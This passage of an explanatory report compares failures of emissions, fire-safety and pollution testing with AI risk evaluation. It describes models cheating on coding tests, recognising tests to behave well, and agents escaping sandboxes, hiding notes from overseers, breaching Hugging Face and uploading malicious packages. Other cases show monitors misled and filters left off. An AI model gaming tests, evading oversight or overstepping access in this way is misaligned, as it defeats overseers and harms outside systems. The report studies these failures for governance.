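The gap is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which run on both a battery and an engine. In 2023 they emitted about five times their official value on average, up from about 3.7 times in 2021, mainly because the official formula assumes that people drive on electricity much more than they do. A manufacturer can therefore lower its official average by selling more plug-in hybrids, without tampering with any car. Among cars other than zero-emission models, official emissions fell by 16 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions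 fell by 1 per cent.

Volkswagen deliberately cheated on tests for a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides. Its engineers wrote software that recognised when a car was being tested and ran the emissions controls properly only during the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount on the road. Volkswagen acknowledged that about 11 million diesel cars worldwide had the software. Researchers discovered the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. A stricter laboratory limit would not have exposed the software.

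The EU has since begun routinely measuring cars in real use. New cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, and the law requires the Commission to use the data to check that official values remain representative, according to the European Environment Agency. The EU corrected the formula for plug-in hybrids in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027. But a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend further corrections, according to newmobility.news' *PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026).

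Real-use data also arrive late. The newest meter readings for the June 2026 report came from cars registered in 2023, partly because mechanics and inspectors have had to collect many of them during visits, with the owner's consent. And a manufacturer can fairly object that it doesn't control how often a customer plugs in the car.

### The cladding tests behind Grenfell

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. It spread fast mainly because of the panels on the outside walls, which had a 3-millimetre core of polyethylene between two thin sheets of aluminium. The manufacturer, Arconic, had commissioned fire tests on these panels more than twelve years earlier.

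Builders could rivet the panels in place or fold them into trays, called cassettes, that hang on hidden rails. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes a French laboratory's tests of both forms in December 2004. The riveted panels appeared to achieve class B, the third-highest of the seven European grades for reaction to fire. In 2016 an Arconic manager wrote in an internal email that the company had got this result by "arranging" the system to pass. The Inquiry could not establish what the company had arranged, but noted that the tested system had a gap of at least 50 millimetres behind the panels, while later tests used a more realistic 20 millimetres.

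The cassette test went so badly that the laboratory stopped it after 850 seconds, when the rate of heat release exceeded 400 kilowatts. Arconic treated the result as a fluke, didn't repeat the test at the time, and told customers that both forms of the panel were class B. The panels didn't reach that class in any of its later tests.

The British Board of Agrément, a commercial body whose certificates customers relied on, asked Arconic in May 2007 for fire data on the polyethylene panels. Arconic sent only the result for the riveted panels, although its contract required it to disclose any test data it had. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the company had deliberately and dishonestly concealed the test on the cassette panels. The Board was also wrong to agree to certify the product in general, because the French report on the riveted panels limited the classification to that form.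 The panels on Grenfell Tower were cassettes.

The cassette test gave an accurate warning. The system failed because Arconic decided which results the certifier saw and influenced how the laboratory tested the riveted panels. A regulator can reduce selective reporting by making firms register each test before they run it and disclose every result. But firms may run fewer exploratory tests if any bad result could count against them.

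### What AI developers can do to a score

An AI developer may want a high score or a low one, depending on the test. A company that sells coding software wants a high score on coding tests, as does a provider that has to pass a test of acceptable answers, such as the Chinese question banks. But a developer whose model is close to a threshold for dangerous abilities has a reason to prefer a low score, and the easiest way to get one is to make little effort to elicit the model's full abilities.

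If a model completes a simulated attack in 20 per cent of attempts, a developer that allows one attempt will report a 20 per cent success rate. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is about 89 per cent, which is closer to what a patient attacker would experience. Both figures are correct, but an outsider who saw only the first could not tell whether the developer had deliberately held back elicitation to keep the model below a threshold. There is no good public evidence that a frontier developer has done this.

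Choosing favourable runs has a similar effect. If an unsafe model has a 10 per cent chance of passing a safety test by luck, a developer that runs the test five times and reports the best result has a 41 per cent chance of reporting a pass. Fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting all of them prevents most of this with little extra effort.

Training on test material is the best documented of these problems. A developer can do it by accident, because models are trained on huge collections of public text and many tests are public. Gasser and colleagues note that OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 report that it had inadvertently included several standard tests in the training data.

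### Coding tests that models had already seen

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads the description of a bug and writes a fix, which hidden tests then check. The benchmark became a standard measure of coding ability, and OpenAI used such tests to track abilities under its safety framework. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers stop reporting scores on it.

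OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of these, its reasoning drew on knowledge of a later version of the software. OpenAI competes with the makers of the other two models, but its strongest evidence was about its own model.

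Many of the problems were also faulty. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model often failed, and 59.4 per cent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set) had serious defects, such as tests that rejected correct fixes. If all of those were impossible without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent, which left so little room for improvement that a higher score could have come from memorisation rather than greater skill.

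OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. By July 2026 OpenAI had audited that test as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human check found 27.4 per cent of the tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1 per cent. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. If no model could solve a broken task, scores would stop at about 70 per cent. Some of the score above that level may come from tests that accepted incomplete fixes.

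The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes an experiment by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own competing model. Cursor found that 63 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions used a fix the model had looked up in the project history or on the web. When Cursor blocked those sources, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent.

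Copied solutions made up about 55 points of the model's original score, but blocking access lowered the score by only 14 points. This suggests that the model could have solved many of the tasks without copying, and apparently copied because it was easier. A regulator who subtracted every copied answer would therefore underestimate the model's ability.

OpenAI's preferred remedy is for experts to write tests privately and for trained reviewers to grade the answers, which it acknowledges takes a lot of resources. Secrecy also makes a test's mistakes harder to find. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes how one person audited the entire set and judged 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. No outsider could have done this with a secret test. A firm that fails a secret test also can't easily challenge the result. If testers run their secret questions on a developer's computers, they have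 to trust the developer not to keep the questions.

Changing the test regularly limits how long a leak matters, but new tests can be flawed. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems for SWE-bench Verified, and the final set still had defects that OpenAI found later. A regulator would also have to work out which score on each new test matched the old cut-off. Gasser and colleagues propose sunset clauses, under which a test expires unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. This would at least force regulators to check the test, but a law that relied on it would have a gap if it expired before a replacement was ready.

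### When the model itself cheats

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded deliberate manipulation of a measure from its results because the models it studied weren't capable enough to do it, but called it entirely plausible that later models would be. In June 2026, METR published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the model's cheating made the result almost impossible to interpret.

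METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the test uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In some tasks it obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

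| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

If a law required extra safeguards at a time horizon of 50 hours, whether they applied would depend on how cheating was scored. There is a reasonable case for each scoring rule. Counting cheating as failure shows what the model achieved within the rules, but treats tasks the model might have solved honestly as ones it couldn't do. Counting cheating as success treats finding the answer as doing the work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that best distinguish strong models, so the uncertainty became enormous.

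A law could fix the scoring rule in advance, which would stop a developer or a tester from choosing the most convenient result afterwards, but it wouldn't make the result more accurate. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers who used the same scoring rule could still get different results.

METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress, and judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Using several measures was sensible, but it meant that expert judgement replaced a precise-looking test, and that OpenAI supplied part of the evidence.

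GPT-5.6 Sol could have learned to cheat without anyone telling it to. Gasser and colleagues draw this contrast between AI and Volkswagen, where people wrote the software that recognised the test. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during a test, however, so Gasser and colleagues go too far in writing that AI models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is going on. Models adapt earlier, when a developer trains them on automatically graded tasks and rewards whatever gets a passing grade, including shortcuts that the grader misses.

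METR caught the cheating partly because it could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. It commended OpenAI for not training the model on the content of that text, because such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. METR added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. So a regulator that rewards developers for a low rate of detected cheating could get models that cheat less or models that hide it better, and it couldn't tell which from the rate alone.

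### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness makes this harder, because a model that detects a test may behave well only during the test. METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. Gasser and colleagues cite direct evidence that leading models can recognise an evaluation and sometimes its purpose.

Researchers have two main ways to measure whether a model recognises tests. They can show it records of tests and of ordinary use and ask it to tell them apart, which shows whether it can recognise a test when asked. They can also count how often its written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. This shows whether the model recognises tests without being asked, but misses any recognition it doesn't write down. Rates from either method depend heavily on how artificial the tests look, so a single percentage for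 a model's awareness would mean little.

What matters to a regulator is how much awareness changes the result. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction r of real cases, recognises a fraction a of its tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. The rate of misbehaviour that testers observe is then:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = (1 - a)\,r$$

If r is 10 per cent and the model recognises half its tests, testers will observe a rate of 5 per cent. If it recognises nine in ten, they will observe 1 per cent. The model would look five times safer because it had become better at recognising tests. A real model, however, may recognise a test and behave no differently, or mistake a real task for a test. Testers therefore need to know both how often a model recognises a test and whether its behaviour changes when it does.

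More realistic tests reduce the difference between testing and real use, but they are expensive to build, and a test of an attack on a power grid can't use a real grid. Monitoring models after release avoids the need to imitate real use. Gasser and colleagues report that a March 2026 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found such monitoring underdeveloped compared with testing before release. Unlike fuel meters, it also raises a privacy problem, because records of how people use a chatbot contain their private conversations. Like backtesting, it works for common failures such as jailbreaks but not for rare catastrophes, so the decision to release a model still has to depend on tests that the model may recognise as tests.

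## Where reported and actual hazard have differed

A developer's reported risk can be too high or too low. In principle, one could tell which by comparing each rating with what people later learned about the model.

| | Later evidence points to low hazard | Later evidence points to high hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Reported risk above the threshold | Possible overstatement | The warning was sound |
| Reported risk below the threshold | The low rating was sound | Possible understatement |

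The mismatches are only "possible" errors because strong safeguards can justify a low rating for a hazardous model. Evidence counts against that rating only if it shows that the safeguards were weaker, or the model more capable or worse behaved, than the developer claimed.

Catastrophic risks can rarely be included in the table, because a few years without a disaster are little evidence of how large the risk was. Responding to a warning can also make it harder to tell whether the warning was correct. If a developer reports a high biological risk, adds safeguards and nobody makes a weapon, the safeguards may have worked or the danger may never have existed.

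Researchers therefore substitute narrower evidence. A controlled trial can measure how much a model helps people with part of a dangerous task. An incident shows that a model can cause harm in the real world, but not how often it will. An independent test shows whether someone outside the company can reproduce the developer's result.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence of possible overstatement comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners with laboratory work. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to leading AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory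 for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without instructions on how to do the tasks.

The tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The AI models ran without the safety filters that companies normally add.

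Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). These numbers are so small that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

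After the trial, Hong and colleagues decided to combine all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with AI reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it, although the estimated probability of at least some benefit was 85.5 per cent.

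The trial had less statistical power than its designers intended. They had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the success rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

In a companion survey, other specialists and experienced forecasters also overestimated how often novices would succeed, and probably how much AI would help them. They predicted success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. This matters for developers' ratings because developers also ask experts to judge what a model's test results mean for a real attack.

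Written tests would also have been misleading. Leading models already outperformed experts on several of them, yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences, and a novice may not know enough to notice.

### Whether the precautions of 2025 went too far

Participants used some of the models that developers had placed in higher risk categories as a precaution. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic provisionally treated as over its lower biological threshold, was available from the start, and GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High, was available for the last two weeks.

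The trial doesn't show that either classification was wrong. The thresholds concern "significant" or "meaningful" help to novices, but don't define either word numerically. The trial's results are compatible with both a 1.4-fold improvement, which might not qualify, and a 2.6-fold improvement, which probably would. The companies had said only that they couldn't rule out that their models met the thresholds, and the trial leaves that possibility open.

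A precaution can also be right even if it later proves unnecessary. Suppose a company loses 1 unit by adding unneeded safeguards, and the public loses 50 if needed ones are missing. Adding safeguards is then worthwhile whenever the chance of needing them is above 2 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent, nine out of ten such precautions will prove unnecessary, but taking them will still have been the right decision each time.

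The trial's researchers provided equipment and materials and simplified some tasks, so a novice attempting a real attack alone would probably do worse. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and someone more skilled at questioning the models might do better. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the study's design.

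Developers might also exaggerate danger to advertise how powerful their models are. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, suggested that some industry warnings about human extinction could be part of companies' marketing, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She added that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Marketing explains the biology classifications less convincingly, because they committed the companies to extra safeguards that can also hinder legitimate biologists.

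The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of 2026, because its newest model was Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and later models may make fewer of the mistakes that held novices back. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the models on 1 September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test where experts average 0.221. Anthropic still couldn't say with full confidence whether the model had crossed the company's lower biological threshold, and again treated it as if it had.

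No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published, so it isn't yet known whether these models are as good at helping a beginner do laboratory work as they are at answering questions about biology. High test scores can't show this, since the 2025 models also beat experts on written tests.

### The agents that left OpenAI's tests

Whether AI developers had understated risks became a public issue in the summer of 2026, after models under test at several of them reached computer systems outside the test. Virkkunen named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and some independent evaluators when she spoke to the Commission's Scientific Panel in October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The article gives no details of the Google DeepMind and Meta cases, so it is not enough to judge whether either company had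 understated a risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long accounts of their own cases.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July attack on Hugging Face to May. During training, AI agents (copies of a model that act on their own) began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store, although OpenAI had not enabled them to communicate. They also found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the store in early July didn't realise how significant it was. Engineers rebuilt the store and testing resumed.

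By 8 July the agents had restored the notes and the internet connection. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to a hacking test. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several warning signs.

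The case doesn't fit neatly into the table. OpenAI had already assessed earlier models at High for cyber, but it had overestimated its containment, even though it had tested the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents worked. The company's account gives no earlier risk rating for the internal research model behind most of the attack. A regulator who read only the reports on released models would have learned very little about that model.

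Safeguards account for some of the difference between OpenAI's products and its internal tests. The tests ran without the protections applied to customers' models and without the company's monitoring of models' written reasoning. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal settings. A product can therefore be accurately rated as low risk while a similar model poses a much larger risk inside the company.

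The test contributed to the problem. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their notes were among those 198. To measure a hazard, OpenAI had given very persistent agents tasks that may have had no legitimate solution.

OpenAI mostly revised its practices. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be a generous test, because investigators used lessons from the incident to improve the monitoring.

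In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyber. The company describes the upcoming model's abilities as a separate reason for stronger safeguards, so the announcement was not a revision of this kind.

### Anthropic's second explanation

Anthropic changed both its explanation and its practices. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models regularly described the real internet as a simulation.

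Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation in a later assessment. It was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Investigators reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that its internet access was real, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

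Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted by the exercise. When investigators added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, but in most reruns it continued.

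These findings affect how much weight Anthropic's earlier reports deserve. The company acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of such severe misalignment, or behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. The incidents were also worse than the behaviour described in its system cards.

The checks may have failed because the incidents were rare. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found six runs involved in the three incidents disclosed in July, or roughly one run in 23,500. At that rate, a check of 1,000 runs would have about a 4 per cent chance of including one. But when Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time.

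The behaviour was probably rare because the situation was rare. Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. Even a perfectly calculated average over many ordinary tests would have hidden the problem.

Separately, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection can't explain the actions. Anthropic had not yet assessed the transcripts when it published its account of the other incidents. Mythos Preview had no cyber rating that the institute's earlier results could contradict, because Anthropic's main policy set no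 cyber threshold.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models could contribute to a catastrophe. It had judged this risk "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, it judged the risk very low but higher than for previous models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, repeated the "very low" rating for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and reported no new concerns about Opus 5.

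Six days later Anthropic disclosed the incidents. It raised the rating to "low" in its August Risk Report and kept it there in the system card of 1 September. Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". In the August report, it added that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic therefore presented the change as a larger margin for error, without conceding that the earlier rating had been wrong.

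Anthropic's later assessment is stronger evidence that the company had understated the risk, because it found that pre-release checks had missed severe misalignment. Some of the evidence also predated the ratings. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, before Anthropic published its rating of that model, but the company didn't discover this until months later.

The July statement about Opus 5 may still have been correct. In the recreated exercise, Opus 5 took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5, and only after writing, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. The company had compared Opus 5 with earlier models. If those models were worse than the company knew, the comparison could be accurate even though the rating was too low.

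It is hard to say how much the incidents should have changed the rating. The rating concerns actions that could greatly raise the odds of a global catastrophe, and none of the incidents came close to that. Anthropic found that each model worked alone, kept to its assigned exercise and did not try to hide what it had done. Outsiders also can't tell how large the revision was, since "very low" and "low" could differ by a factor of two or a hundred.

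### Filters that were not running

Anthropic's August report also revealed a simpler problem with its biological safeguards. To keep the risk from known chemical and biological weapons low, the company relies partly on classifiers that block dangerous requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document, describes an eleven-month gap in this protection that the company had not noticed earlier. As a result, Anthropic retroactively downgraded its assessment of that category.

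The Next Web also describes an access route that stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the route made Mythos Preview available without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

A missing filter doesn't prove that anyone got dangerous help. But if a company bases a low risk rating on its safeguards, the rating is unreliable for any use they don't cover. This error is much easier to find than a bad forecast about pandemics, because a company's records can show whether a filter was running.

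### Why a company that searches harder may report more

Which incidents are known depends partly on how thoroughly each company searches. Anthropic's original search missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. The company found the set in August while preparing records for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

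This is reassuring, but both searches relied on AI to identify bad behaviour, so they could both have missed the same things. Anthropic also found that one set of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated.

Suppose one company has four incidents and finds and reports them all, while a less careful company has 20 but finds and reports only two. A regulator that punished companies according to the number of incidents they reported would therefore encourage them to search less.

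ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

The sample also overrepresents dangerous conditions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents happened while models were attempting hacking exercises without their normal safeguards, so they are poor evidence of how often those models would cause harm in ordinary use. Nobody can use these cases to calculate what share of low ratings are wrong, because a model with a low rating and no incident attracts no attention.

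### Whether anyone broke the law

No regulator appears to have found that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law in these incidents. Whether they broke European law depends partly on whether the AI Act applied, since it excludes research done before a model reaches the market. The lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that the Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or tests before release, so incidents in test environments may not be covered.

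The Commission takes a broader view. Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official told reporters it would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. On this view, a test that began outside the law could come under it because of what the model did.

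The exclusion also doesn't apply to every model involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, copied some private data during the Hugging Face incident, and two models in Anthropic's incidents were production models.

For models that the Act does cover, developers must assess and reduce risks, including those from development, and report serious incidents. According to ECO, Virkkunen said that the companies had reported their incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had already asked them about their use of outside experts and their monitoring of models on the market. On 6 November it then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe.

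The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It could learn from the answers whether the incidents had changed the companies' risk estimates or only their security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Anthropic's September system card had already given weak evidence of this, since Mythos 5.1 was among the best models the company had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

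The Commission received the replies on 24 November and had imposed no penalty, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings before the end of the year, although the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher.

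California's law covers internal use, but the harm disclosed so far is well below the law's definition of a catastrophe. The law also bans misleading statements, but it exempts reasonable estimates made in good faith. A company could still be liable for breaking a promise in its own framework. Virkkunen said that several American states were investigating.

A developer can therefore comply with the law while the hazard from its models grows, either because the law doesn't cover a particular use or because it protects honest mistakes. The European case could narrow that protection. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission treats them that way, it will have to decide how good a developer's assessment should have been before anyone knew what the models would do.

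## Outside checks on developers' estimates

The Commission will need evidence from someone other than the developer to decide how good the developer's risk assessment should have been. An outside checker can provide this evidence, but one that relies on the developer for work has a reason to agree with the developer. A field experiment on factories in western India shows how serious this problem can be and what reduces it.

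### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure air and water pollution on three visits a year. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

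*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial, run with the state's pollution regulator, of a different system. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system for two years, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

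Near the end of the experiment, engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. These are the results there for particles in boiler smoke:

| Readings at plants under the old system | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

Auditors had recorded most plants as just under the limit, where a report would attract little attention. The repeat checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a safe figure without measuring anything.

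Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut such false readings by about 80 per cent. Better auditors can't explain the change, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied. Auditors still reported some false readings under the new system, placing 39 per cent of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat checks.

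Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The size of the average reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

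The regulator's powers probably mattered too. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten, so managers had reason to fear an accurate report. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began.

### What an honest report costs an auditor

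A simple calculation shows why it matters who picks the auditor. Suppose an auditor has n clients, each worth v in future profit. If it honestly reports a violation, it loses that client, at a cost of v. If it files a false report, it keeps the client, but there is a probability q that a repeat check exposes the report and the auditor loses its licence and all its clients. Honesty pays when:

$$q \times n \times v > v \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{1}{n}$$

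An auditor with 15 clients is better off being honest if the chance of exposure is above about 7 per cent, but for an auditor with two clients the chance has to be above 50 per cent. This is a problem for AI because there are few frontier laboratories to audit. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, puts the number at roughly five. A regulator might also hesitate to revoke the licence of one of the few firms able to do the audits.

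Paying a flat fee does little to keep auditors honest, because an unhappy client can still hire someone else the next year. Assigning auditors at random helps much more, because an honest report no longer loses them business. Even a small chance of exposure is then enough to make lying not worth the risk.

### Three questions a checker can answer

The engineers in Gujarat could repeat the same reading at the same chimney, but someone checking an AI risk estimate has to examine several things, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

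Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a particular biology test and to add safeguards if the model scores at least 60 per cent. The model scores 55, and the developer reports a low risk.

| Question | How a checker could answer it | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its framework? | Read the records of the test and the decision | Yes, since it ran the promised test and the score was below 60 |
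| Was the evaluation sound? | Repeat the test with better tools and more attempts | No, since the model can score 70 |
| Is the risk estimate right? | Also estimate how many people would try, how often they would succeed and how well the safeguards work | Perhaps, if few people would try or the model's safeguards are already strong |

A developer could also skip the promised test, and so break its framework, while its estimate of the risk happened to be right.

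Anthropic's recent problems differ in how easily an outsider could have checked for them. An auditor with access to the company's records could have found that its biology filters were not running. Discovering that its pre-release checks missed severe misalignment would have required new and better tests. Even with the test results, nobody can easily say whether the right risk rating was "very low" or "low", because the rating concerns catastrophes too rare to test the estimates against past outcomes.

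Most audit proposals focus on whether the developer followed its framework. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, for example, would have each large developer hire an independent auditor every year to review its compliance, including with its own framework. Khan points out that such an audit doesn't test whether the public report is complete, or whether the developer removed the right passages as trade secrets. She suggests that developers file an unredacted version with a regulator, who could check.

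### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to accept without verification.

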